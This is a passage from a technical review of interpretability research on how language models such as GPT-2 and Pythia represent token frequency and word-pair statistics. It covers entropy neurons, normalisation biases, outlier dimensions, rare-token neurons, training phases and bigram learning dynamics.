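Stolfo and colleagues don't explain the reversal. If the toy example is right, neuron 417 should reduce entropy most when the repeated token is rare. When the repeated token is a common word such as "the", the neuron would suppress the favoured token itself, and entropy could rise. Sorting the repeated tokens by frequency would test this.

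### Entropy neurons act through normalisation

Entropy neurons also change a model's confidence, but they barely affect the logits directly. Gurnee and colleagues noticed these neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, where they had unusually large output weights despite their small direct effect. Training penalises large weights, so the neurons probably had some use beyond their direct effect on the logits.

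The directions of their output weights explain this. The unembedding matrix amplifies some directions of the residual stream more than others, and a singular value decomposition ranks them from most to least amplified. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 directions, the amplification falls close to zero around the 755th. Stolfo and colleagues selected six entropy neurons and found that their output weights lie almost entirely in the last few directions, which they call an effective null space.

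Adding a vector in this space changes the logits very little directly, but it increases the standard deviation of the residual stream, which is the divisor in the final normalisation. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If an entropy neuron makes the divisor one and a half times as large, the logits shrink to 1.33, 0.67 and 0. The probabilities become 56%, 29% and 15%, so the model is less confident but the order of the tokens is the same.

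To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once with the divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed removed much of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss, but made little difference for 100 random neurons. About 80% of the strongest entropy neurons' effect passed through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, compared with 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

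Part of the difference between models may come from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. The version with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so, which leaves more room for entropy neurons. They did not test whether this version also had more entropy neurons.

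One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378, has the opposite effect to neuron 417 on repeated text. Capping its activation reduced prediction entropy by up to 70%, so it normally makes the model less confident that a repetition will continue. The reduction was up to 20% on C4 passages with naturally repeated six-token phrases. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The two neurons come from different models, so this doesn't show that they balance each other within one network.

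### What happens without normalisation

If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should have no effect in a model where the divisor is constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number in one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. They report that the entropy neurons are inactive in the resulting models.

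The models still work well without these neurons. On a filtered version of the Pile, GPT-2 Small's loss was 0.09 higher than the best comparison model's, and GPT-2 XL's was 0.03 higher. On OpenWebText, further training did not close the gap, so normalisation seems to give a small but lasting benefit. The gap doesn't measure the value of entropy neurons alone, because Baroni and colleagues removed every normalisation step, and the extra training may have let other parts of the model take over the neurons' role.

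Baroni and colleagues used the same models to measure the error in the usual formula for direct logit contributions. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the formula's estimate of the head's contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit after subtracting the head's output and recomputing the final normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average effect, compared with zero in the model without normalisation. An attention head usually adds much more to the residual stream than a single neuron does, so the error should be smaller for most neurons other than entropy neurons.

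*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models largely share the same entropy neurons with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. These neurons therefore can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that ablating entropy neurons switched a model between relying on the prompt and relying on stored knowledge more often than ablating random neurons did. Entropy neurons may therefore affect which answer a model gives as well as how confident it is.

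An output in the effective null space may have little effect on entropy. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined sparse autoencoder features that lie in this space. Some changed entropy much more than random features did, and one had a particularly large effect, but others had almost no effect.

### Small changes to the logits can still matter

The term "null space" suggests that changes there don't directly affect the prediction. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested this in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu took the part of the final state in the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced it with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made random changes of the same length.

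The changes along the weakest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much. Xu held the normalisation divisor fixed, so normalisation did not cause this difference.

This happens because only a few tokens are plausible in any context. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" 50% each after "She poured the milk into the". Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The same change to two implausible tokens would have almost no effect, but a measure that adds up logit changes over the whole vocabulary gives both cases the same value. The weakest directions account for little of the variation across the vocabulary, but a large share of the difference between the model's two most likely tokens.

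Token frequency accounts for much of this. Xu also sampled pairs of tokens in proportion to their average predicted probability, so most were common tokens. The weakest directions contained many times more of the difference between the two tokens in these pairs than in pairs sampled uniformly from the vocabulary. The most likely next tokens in a given context differed even more along these directions.

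Entropy neurons in Pythia may therefore directly affect the choice between likely tokens. This would help explain why normalisation accounts for only 30% to 40% of their effect in that family, which includes seven of Xu's ten models. But Xu changed whole groups of directions rather than individual neurons, and the 5% band is wider than the 1% that Stolfo and colleagues used for Pythia. Most of the total excess loss also came from the tenth of documents where it was largest. Comparing the output weights of Pythia's entropy neurons with the differences between the most likely tokens would show whether individual neurons have this direct effect.

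### Biases that supply a constant frequency term

A constant vector is enough to make a model favour common tokens in every context, so no neuron is needed for this. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) proposes initialising the bias of the last layer to the log unigram distribution, which adds a fixed number to each token's logit. The rest of the network can then model context.

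GPT-2 has no such bias on its logits, but it has a learned shift in its final normalisation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that this shift has much of the same effect. They ran GPT-2 on 5,000 sequences from OpenWebText, averaged all the predictions, and compared the average with token frequencies in that corpus. The KL divergence was 0.14 for every size of GPT-2. Removing the shift raised it to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small and 0.34 in GPT-2 Medium, but only to 0.17 in the two largest models.

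In GPT-2 Small, the dot product of the shift with each token's vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 with token frequency. After further training on abstracts of machine learning papers, the correlation with token frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with the original frequencies fell only from 0.78 to 0.73.

Kobayashi and colleagues also weakened the shift while the models generated text. In GPT-2 Large, halving it made the text more varied and raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on human writing only from 12.7 to 12.9. Removing the shift completely raised perplexity to 13.6 in GPT-2 Large and from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 Small. The larger model must therefore represent most frequency information elsewhere or depend on it less.

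The shift may also explain a puzzling result in GPT-2 Small, where Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons changed the KL divergence from the unigram distribution much more than token-frequency neurons did. The final normalisation adds the shift after the division, so when an entropy neuron increases the divisor, it shrinks the context-dependent part of the logits but not the frequency term from the shift. This should move the prediction towards the unigram distribution even if the neuron's output weights contain no information about frequency. Repeating the entropy-neuron ablations without the shift would test this explanation.

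### Outlier dimensions

Large models often have another near-constant source of frequency information. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied dimensions of the final residual stream whose values are extreme on most inputs. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1% by size of all last-layer values from 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They set all the outlier dimensions to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the correct next token.

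| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before and after | Different tokens predicted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0%, 34.3% | 7,504, 11,116 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2%, 41.8% | 8,034, 12,030 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7%, 42.5% | 7,911, 9,026 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4%, 30.2% | 8,029, 1,821 |

Removing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B and removed the other 5,084, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Its accuracy was only 4.7%, but that was much higher than when they kept 36 random dimensions.

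Five of the eight models showed this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outlier dimensions contributed almost nothing to the logits of the tokens they seemed to favour. In StableLM-2-12B, removing them made the predictions less varied. Outlier dimensions are therefore a common but not essential way for models to favour frequent tokens. Macocco and colleagues estimated token frequencies from Wikipedia text rather than each model's training data, so their correlations with frequency are approximate.

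The outlier dimensions don't adjust to context much. When Pythia-12B correctly predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when "the" is the right prediction. The other dimensions have to outweigh this advantage for the model to predict "States".

The outlier dimensions overlap with the other sources of frequency information. In Pythia-12B, 39 entries of the final normalisation's shift were unusually large, and 20 of them were in outlier dimensions. The main directions of the last MLP's output weights also had many of their largest values in these dimensions. Token-frequency neurons are part of that MLP, so their output may reach the logits partly through outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues leave this connection to future work.

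The choice of ablation matters when comparing these results. Stolfo and colleagues used mean ablation, which keeps a neuron's average contribution, whereas zeroing a dimension or deleting a shift removes it. A neuron with the same activation everywhere would therefore show no effect in their experiments, even if its output weights matched v_freq perfectly. Their token-frequency neurons vary the preference for common tokens across contexts, while the shift and the outlier dimensions provide most of the constant preference in models that have them.

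### Are there neurons for rare tokens?

Three studies from 2025 looked for neurons that matter especially for rare tokens. All three mean-ablated neurons in the last MLP layer and ranked them by the average absolute change in loss on rare tokens.

| Study | Definition of rare | Models | Group of most influential neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Specialization* | Below the 50th percentile of frequency | Pythia and GPT-2 | 1.7% of the layer |
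| *Distributed Specialization* | Below the 15th percentile, without the very rarest tokens | Pythia and GPT-2 | About 1% |
| *No Clustering, No Routing* | Below the 50th percentile | Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL | Top 15 to 20 neurons |

In each study, the influence of most of the important neurons fell with their rank, following a power law. The few at the top, called the plateau, had more influence than the power law predicted. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) found no plateau when repeating the ranking with common tokens, and *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) reports the same contrast.

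A plateau for rare tokens could appear even if no neuron specialised in them. Suppose the four-word model predicts the unigram distribution, and a token-frequency neuron subtracts 0.5 times v_freq. The loss rises by 0.29 if the next word is "the" and by 0.03 if it is "is", but it falls by 0.52 if the next word is "forecast". One shift across the whole vocabulary has its largest effect on the rare words. A ranking based on rare tokens would therefore put this neuron near the top, higher than a ranking based on common tokens would.

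Some of the rare-token neurons may therefore be token-frequency neurons. The three studies don't distinguish the two, because they measure only how much the loss changes. Restoring the logits along v_freq after each ablation would show how much influence on rare tokens remains.

The evidence that rare-token neurons work together is also mixed. *Emergent Specialization* divides these neurons into those that boost rare tokens and those that suppress them, and reports an average cosine of 0.41 between activations within these groups, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But a cosine can be high because two neurons have similar average activations. The study's correlations, which remove the averages, were only 0.004 to 0.052 within the groups. In GPT-2 Large, the neurons in each group were no more correlated with each other than random neurons were.

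In their later study, Liu and colleagues found somewhat clearer coordination among rare-token neurons. In five models, describing the activations of these neurons took fewer independent directions than describing those of random neurons. For Pythia 2.8B, the number of directions was 72% of the number of neurons, compared with 89% for the random group.

They also checked whether particular attention heads send information about rare tokens to these neurons. Removing the most influential head changed the neurons' activations no more than removing a random head, but removing all the heads in a layer had a large effect. Liu found the same in Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL. Rare tokens therefore don't seem to have a separate route through attention.

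### Circuits for rare and common tokens

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies larger parts of Pythia and gives another reason to doubt that rare tokens need separate mechanisms. The researchers looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that are enough to perform a task. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model should predict "D". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the Pile, plus a mixed control group. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

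Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections. They call this difference "phantom specialization" because it would usually suggest a different mechanism, but their other results point to a shared one. Connections found for one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In every model larger than 70M parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable when swapped between bands.

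Even repeated searches within the same band produced different circuits that worked equally well. To check that their method could detect real specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules that required different components, and the method found the difference. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement in Pythia gave the same result as the copying task.

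This doesn't rule out rare-token neurons. Each MLP layer is a single unit in these circuits, so they can't show whether rare and common tokens depend on different neurons inside it. In the copying task, the earlier sequence also determines the answer, so a general estimate of token frequency would help little. The 2025 studies measured neurons on ordinary web text, where the next token is often uncertain.

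But the result shows why a different ranking of neurons for rare tokens is weak evidence of a different mechanism. A stronger test would select the plateau neurons on one sample of rare tokens, then ablate them together on new samples of both rare and common tokens. Matching the new samples by the model's uncertainty would help separate the effect of rarity from the effect of difficulty, since rare tokens are usually harder to predict.

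## When in training do neurons come to match corpus statistics?

The neurons described so far come from finished models. For some models, researchers have saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at many points during training. Checkpoints can show when individual neurons start to match corpus counts, and whether the whole model's predictions match them first.

### Unigrams first, then longer sequences

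In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen trained two transformers and two recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time. They tested about 200 checkpoints of each. The models' predictions first approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it.

The clearest evidence comes from rare words. An untrained model gave every word a surprisal, −log₂ p, of 14.9 bits, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 30,000 tokens. "Lollipop" is rarer than one token in 30,000, so its unigram surprisal is above 14.9 bits. Early in training, the surprisal of "lollipop" in one recurrent network rose towards the unigram value before it fell. Learning overall word frequencies can explain why the model temporarily got worse at predicting this word, which general improvement can't.

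The bigram phase is harder to establish because learning unigrams alone also brings predictions closer to the bigram distributions. But all four models kept approaching the bigram distributions after they had started to move away from the unigram distribution, and only later moved away from the bigrams too. Recurrent networks might favour bigrams because they process neighbouring tokens one after the other, but the transformers had no such built-in bias because their position vectors started out random. Chang and Bergen therefore suggest that the order of learning comes from the prediction task itself.

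Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tested this order much more widely in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (October 2025). They used 1,418 combinations of model, random seed and checkpoint. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters, included transformers, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent design), and were trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText. For one word in each of 77,999 web sentences, Michaelov and colleagues compared each model's log probability with log probabilities from n-grams of one to five words in that model's training corpus.

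In every kind of model, the correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on up to five words. Michaelov and colleagues also predicted each model's log probabilities from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The weights on these quantities changed in three phases:

| Phase | Weight on word frequency | Weight on 5-gram probability |
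|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises from about zero to its peak | Falls slightly below zero |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off |

At the peak of the frequency weight, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the model's log probabilities, depending on the model. A model that had learned only word frequency would score 100%, so these high shares are a sign of how little the models had learned at that stage. The share then fell, most in the largest Pythia models, but stayed above 50% to the end of training. Smaller models also kept a larger weight on frequency and a smaller one on 5-grams, perhaps because they have less capacity for longer patterns.

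Michaelov and colleagues conclude that even fully trained models give common words too much probability. They base this on the positive weight that word frequency keeps in their regression alongside the 5-gram estimate. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the order of the phases. When a five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, their method uses the four-word estimate multiplied by 0.4, and continues down to single words if necessary. They also chose test sentences that were absent from the training text, so many of the 5-gram values probably come from shorter sequences. The weight on frequency could partly make up for errors in those values. The regression also doesn't measure how often common words occur in such contexts, which is needed to tell whether models overpredict them.

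The phases also vary more in timing than in order. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the pattern was reversed for the two sizes of GPT-2. Models that processed about 0.5 million tokens per training step generally reached each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which processed about 2 million. The amount of text a model has processed therefore doesn't determine when it enters each phase.

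Models may learn in stages partly because training slows down near simple solutions. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) finds that solutions based on shorter n-grams are near-stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero. A model that has learned to use one previous token would improve slowly for a while before it learned to use two. But this result concerns transformers that estimate n-gram probabilities from the prompt, so it may not apply to n-gram statistics learned from a training corpus.

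None of these results show where in the model the statistics are stored. For instance, the learned shift in the final normalisation could account for the whole unigram phase without any neuron taking part.

### The German neuron in Pythia 70M

Quirke and colleagues followed individual neurons through the checkpoints of Pythia 70M. To find neurons that detect German, they recorded each neuron's activation on 10,000 German and 10,000 English tokens from the European Parliament section of the Pile. They used 16,000 of each neuron's activations to fit the threshold that best separated the two languages, and tested it on the other 4,000. They scored each threshold with F1, which combines the share of German tokens correctly labelled with the share of "German" labels that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and labelling every token as German would score 0.67.

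The best detector was neuron 669 in layer 3 (L3N669), with an F1 of 0.97. This is the German neuron described earlier, which on average strongly raises 188 frequent German tokens but barely raises 188 frequent English tokens. The lists contain only tokens with at least one letter, so the comparison excludes numbers and punctuation.

This is a match to the unigram statistics of one part of the corpus. The relevant target is the shift from a token's frequency in the whole corpus to its frequency in German text:

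log p(b | German) − log p(b)

The shift equals −log p(German) for every token that occurs only in German text. As with the years after "in", a neuron could therefore match this part of the target by raising all these tokens equally, without storing how common each one is.

Quirke and colleagues use "contextual n-gram circuit" to mean the neuron L3N669 and the later layers that depend on it to continue certain German trigrams. They note that the parts of the circuit that recognise the trigrams don't correspond to single neurons.

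The checkpoints show that the two parts of this circuit formed long before the model connected them. Pythia's checkpoints are close together at first and then 1,000 steps apart, so the table also gives the training step (out of 143,000), assuming checkpoint 0 is the untrained model.

| Checkpoint | Step | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 512 | The model learns to predict almost all the selected trigrams, and many German detectors appear |
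| 13 | 3,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | Its F1 reaches 0.97; until about this point, ablating it barely affects the trigrams |
| 100 | 90,000 | Ablating it raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

By the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on the trigrams. This is partly a result of how Quirke and colleagues selected them. They chose trigrams that the finished model depended on the neuron to predict, looking for a large rise in loss after ablation, a low loss with the neuron intact, and an indirect effect larger than the direct one. The sample would therefore miss trigrams that depended on the neuron only early in training.

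The selection can't explain why the model predicted the same trigrams well at checkpoint 10 without using the neuron. It also doesn't affect the 10% figure, which comes from German text in general. The evidence that the neuron detected German before the model relied on it is therefore fairly strong, though it comes from one neuron in one small model.

It is less clear why the model came to rely on the neuron. The loss on the trigrams hardly improved after checkpoint 10, so the connection seems to have brought no benefit there. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the connection reduces interference. A model has far more n-grams to recognise than neurons, so n-grams have to share neurons, and unrelated text may partly activate the wrong neurons. Requiring German text would prevent a German trigram from adding noise to English predictions. If so, the benefit should appear in the loss on English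 or other non-German text rather than on German trigrams.

The sudden change around checkpoint 10 may also be partly due to the training schedule. Pythia's learning rate starts near zero and rises during a warm-up period, and the model learned to predict English and German in general at about the same time as it learned the trigrams. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the warm-up may explain why so much appeared together. If they are right, the training step at which a neuron appears depends on the schedule as well as on the statistics it matches.

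### Most early detectors disappear

L3N669 was unusual in keeping its accuracy. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons with an F1 above 0.85 at some point in training, about 2% of the 12,288 in the model. Most appeared around checkpoint 10 and had lost their accuracy by checkpoint 15. For most of the 229, ablating the neuron on its own had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language.

A neuron can therefore separate two languages almost perfectly even if the model makes little use of it. This may be because German and English differ in so many ways that a neuron that responds to, say, common German word endings would also pass as a German detector. As training continued, such a neuron could take on a narrower role and fail the test. Quirke and colleagues leave the question open.

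A match in the output weights raises a different problem of dating. The unembedding matrix changes during training too, so a neuron's effect on a token can grow even if the neuron itself stays the same. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) separates the two sources of change for a token with unembedding vector w and a final state h:

Δlogit = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The first term comes from the change in the state, the second from the change in the unembedding vector, and the third from both changing together. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B ranks the ungrammatical "is" above "are". Multiplying the same early state by the finished model's unembedding matrix ranks "are" higher. The early state already contained the information needed to choose the right verb, but the early matrix did not turn it into the right prediction.

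The same formula applies to a neuron, with its output weights in place of h. Suppose a neuron's output weights stay at (1, 0) while the vector for "und" grows from (0.2, 0) to (1, 0). At an activation of 1, the neuron's contribution to the logit for "und" rises from 0.2 to 1 only because that vector grew. Computing W_U w_out twice at each checkpoint, once with that checkpoint's W_U and once with the final W_U, would show how much of an increase in the match with corpus statistics comes from changes in the neuron's output weights.

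### Why gradient descent produces bigram counts

Im and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for training to write word-pair statistics into weights at all. Their bigram matrix, introduced earlier, has one entry for each trigger a and next token b:

B(a, b) = p(a)·p(b|a) − p(a)/|V|

One can compute an entry by hand for the toy corpus "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept". It has seven different words. The last word has no successor, so the model makes nine predictions, three of them after "the". "Cat" follows "the" in two of those three cases. The entry is

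B(the, cat) = 3/9 · 2/3 − (3/9)/7 = 0.222 − 0.048 = 0.175

The first gradient step produces this number. An untrained model gives each of the seven words a probability of 1/7. After each "the", the gradient raises the weight from "the" to the word that follows and lowers the weights to all seven words in proportion to their predicted probabilities. Over the three occurrences of "the", the weight to "cat" gains 2 and loses 3/7, and dividing by nine predictions gives 0.175. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight after one step is 0.0175.

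Entries in the matrix are larger for frequent triggers as well as for reliable ones. "The" always follows "on" in this corpus, but "on" occurs only once, so B(on, the) is 0.095. The model therefore learns what follows "the" faster than what follows "on".

Im and colleagues prove that the output matrix stays close to sηB for a number of steps, where s is the number of steps taken and η is the learning rate. The matrices inside attention grow more slowly. The value matrix, which determines what attention copies, grows roughly in proportion to s²η², and the attention-pattern matrix, which determines where attention copies from, roughly in proportion to s⁴η⁴. After ten steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the multipliers are 0.05 for the output matrix, about 0.001 for the value matrix and about 0.0000005 for the attention-pattern matrix. The model therefore learns to predict from the current token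 alone before it learns to predict from context.

The theory doesn't by itself explain why unigrams come before bigrams, because each trigger has its own row of weights. Adding one bias per token, shared by all contexts, would explain this. The first gradient step for token b's bias is the sum of b's entries over all triggers, which is p(b) − 1/|V|. If "the" makes up 5% of a large corpus and "of the" makes up 0.5% of all pairs, the shared bias for "the" grows about ten times as fast as the weight from "of" to "the". The final normalisation in both GPT-2 and Pythia contains a shift that can act as this bias.

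### How far the theory reaches

The proof requires several simplifications. The transformer has only attention layers, so it has none of the MLP neurons this report discusses. Each token has its own dimension, so a vocabulary of 3,000 words needs vectors of length 3,000. All weights start at or very near zero, and each training step uses the whole dataset. Real language models train on small batches, usually with optimisers such as Adam. These optimisers make step sizes more equal across weights, which would weaken the advantage of frequent triggers.

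The guarantee is also short. For a network with L layers and sequences of T tokens, it covers at most

s ≤ (1/η) · min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

steps. Im and colleagues tested a three-layer model on sequences of 200 tokens with a learning rate of 0.005, for which this gives five steps. The model trained for about 3,200.

The near-perfect fit reported earlier therefore lasted far longer than the proof guarantees. But the low learning rate probably left this model close to its starting point. If the output matrix is 16 times B (3,200 × 0.005), a pair that makes up 0.5% of all pairs has a weight of about 0.08, which changes the odds by 8%.

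The run with a learning rate of 0.05 is more informative because its loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35. After 30 of the 100 passes through the data, every matrix still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the theory's prediction. Im and colleagues then removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time. The loss rose from 5.35 to 8.29 when they removed it from the output matrix, to between 6.19 and 6.53 for the value matrices, and to at most 5.36 for the attention patterns.

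A loss of 8.29 is worse than the 8.01 from guessing uniformly among 3,000 words. The model clearly depends on the bigram component of its output matrix. However, everything attention contributes also passes through this matrix, so the rise in loss doesn't measure the value of bigram prediction alone.

In Pythia-1.4B, token similarities agree with the theory early in training. To see what the MLPs add, Im and colleagues compared each layer's output with and without its MLP. The fit to the theory was similar either way except in the first layer, where the MLP seems to produce much of the structure that the theory predicts for the value matrix. Unigram neurons in GPT-2 are also mostly in the first two layers, but the comparison removes a whole MLP at a time, so the result can't be attributed to particular neurons.

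### From a weight matrix to a neuron

Neurons learn by the same kind of update as unembedding vectors. *Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) derives how a token's unembedding vector changes during training in any model that multiplies a final state by an unembedding matrix, including models with MLPs. The vector moves towards the final states at positions where the token comes next, and away from final states where the model already predicts the token.

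The same calculus gives the update for a neuron's output weights. Take a last-layer neuron with an activation of 1 on trigger a and 0 elsewhere, and ignore the final normalisation. One step of gradient descent changes its output weights by

η · p(a) · Σ_b [p(b|a) − q(b|a)] · u_b

where q(b|a) is the probability that the model currently gives b after a, averaged over contexts. So the neuron doesn't learn the bigram distribution as such. It learns the difference between that distribution and what the rest of the model already predicts.

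What a neuron comes to match should therefore depend on when it forms. In the four-word "weather" example, the bracket has these values:

| Model's prediction after "weather" | the | is | forecast | patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for every word | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Unigram distribution | −0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bigram distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start of training, the neuron would learn to lower the probability of "patterns", because 20% is less than a uniform guess of 25%. After the unigram phase, it would learn to raise that probability, because "patterns" is twice as common after "weather" as elsewhere. Once the rest of the model predicts the bigram distribution, only differences between contexts can change the neuron further.

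Whole models learn unigrams first, so most token detectors should match the shift from unigram to bigram better than the log bigram itself. Researchers could test this directly by using Pythia's checkpoints and public training text to score each detector against both targets throughout training.

### Do neurons keep their roles?

Nandan and colleagues measured whether universal neurons, which behave alike in separately trained models, stay universal as training continues. They examined five versions of GPT-2 small after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of 400,000 steps. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. It also rose slightly under a stricter threshold, where it was about 2%, and a looser one, where it was about 10%.

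Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable. Some neurons that dropped out may have changed very little, since a small fall in correlation can take a neuron below the threshold.

The set of universal neurons still changed somewhat. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so about 1,750 were universal at 100,000 steps and about 2,050 at 200,000. If at least 80% of the earlier group remained universal, up to a third of the later group were new.

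Nandan and colleagues describe these universal neurons as emerging early, but their first checkpoint is at step 100,000, a quarter of the way through training. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer of similar size on the same corpus, with the same number of tokens per step, and it went through the unigram and n-gram phases within 4,000 steps. The universal neurons could have formed during those phases or at any time in the 96,000 steps between then and the first checkpoint.

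This gap in the checkpoints may also explain why universal neurons look much more stable than the German detectors in Pythia 70M. Most of the German detectors appeared and disappeared within the first 5,000 steps, a period that Nandan and colleagues did not examine. The two studies also select neurons differently, so a fair comparison would apply the same test to both kinds of neuron from the start of training.

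Persistence here also refers only to activations. A neuron that responded to "weather" at all three checkpoints would count as persistent even if its output weights had stopped raising "forecast".

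## Are word-pair statistics held in single neurons or spread across many?

Word-pair statistics seem to be mostly spread out. Much of the information is in the embedding matrices, which contain no neurons. The first MLP layer adds a large share, and some of the rest is in small groups of neurons that span several layers. Single neurons called token detectors can respond to single words, but nobody has shown that a model depends on one such neuron to predict what follows its word.

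### What the embeddings can store

In the zero-layer model that Elhage and colleagues describe, the product W_U W_E is the whole bigram table, with one entry for each pair of current token and possible next token. In larger models, they expect this product to cover only what other components leave out.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports about 130 million different pairs in one web corpus, out of the 2.5 billion possible with GPT-2's vocabulary. The embedding matrix of the smallest GPT-2 has only 39 million numbers, so it can't store each pair separately.

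The model has to compress the bigram table, and the width of the residual stream limits the table's rank. In the smallest GPT-2, every row of W_U W_E is a weighted sum of the same 768 vectors, so the table has a rank of at most 768. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes that softmax can raise the rank of the log probabilities by at most one. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if the true table has a higher rank than this, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context. The model can still get the most likely token right, so the errors may fall on less likely tokens.

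*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) tested the limit by training output matrices of restricted rank on the final states of larger models. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analysed a simpler bigram predictor with fixed random embeddings and a squared-error loss. When the embeddings had fewer dimensions than the data had distinct current tokens, some error remained no matter how much text was added.

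Neurons can't remove the limit on rank, because their output passes through the same residual stream and W_U, but they can make a token's predictions depend nonlinearly on its embedding. With 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, many embeddings are weighted sums of others, and a linear map gives them the same weighted sums of the others' logits. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the embeddings are (1, 0) for "New", (0, 1) for "San" and (1, 1) for "of". The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "York", (0, 1) for "Francisco" and (−1, −1) for "the". The direct path then works for "New" and "San", but after "of" it gives "York" and "Francisco" a logit of 1 each and "the" a logit of −2.

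A ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1 has an activation of 1 on "of" and 0 on the other two words. With output weights (−2, −2), it changes the state for "of" to (−1, −1), so "the" gets a logit of 2 and the two city names get −1 each. The rows for "New" and "San" stay the same.

A model with no layers could use (−1, −1) as the embedding of "of". In a full model, attention and the MLPs also need the embedding to identify the token, so it can't be chosen only to fit the bigram table. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Ignoring normalisation, the direct path therefore gives "forecast" after "weather" the same score as "weather" after "forecast", which is wrong for most pairs.

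A neuron that responds only to the current token adds a very simple table of its own, with the entry

a(x) · c(b)

for current token x and next token b, where a(x) is the activation and c(b) is the effect of the output weights on b. This table has a rank of one. It can hold a single row, as a token detector does, but it can equally hold the same preference for many rows at once.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes a one-layer model, trained on children's stories, in which the embeddings held the clearest bigrams and the MLP mostly adjusted those that depend on context, including punctuation.

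### Searching for the smallest bigram predictor

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen searched for a small subset of a model's parameters that predicts bigrams when all the others are set to zero. They always kept the embeddings and the normalisation parameters. The search did not assume that bigram statistics are stored in neurons.

The search leaves the trained weights as they are and learns a mask. Each weight gets one trainable number, which a sigmoid function turns into a value between 0 and 1, and the weight is multiplied by that value. Training minimises

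cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model) + λ · average mask value

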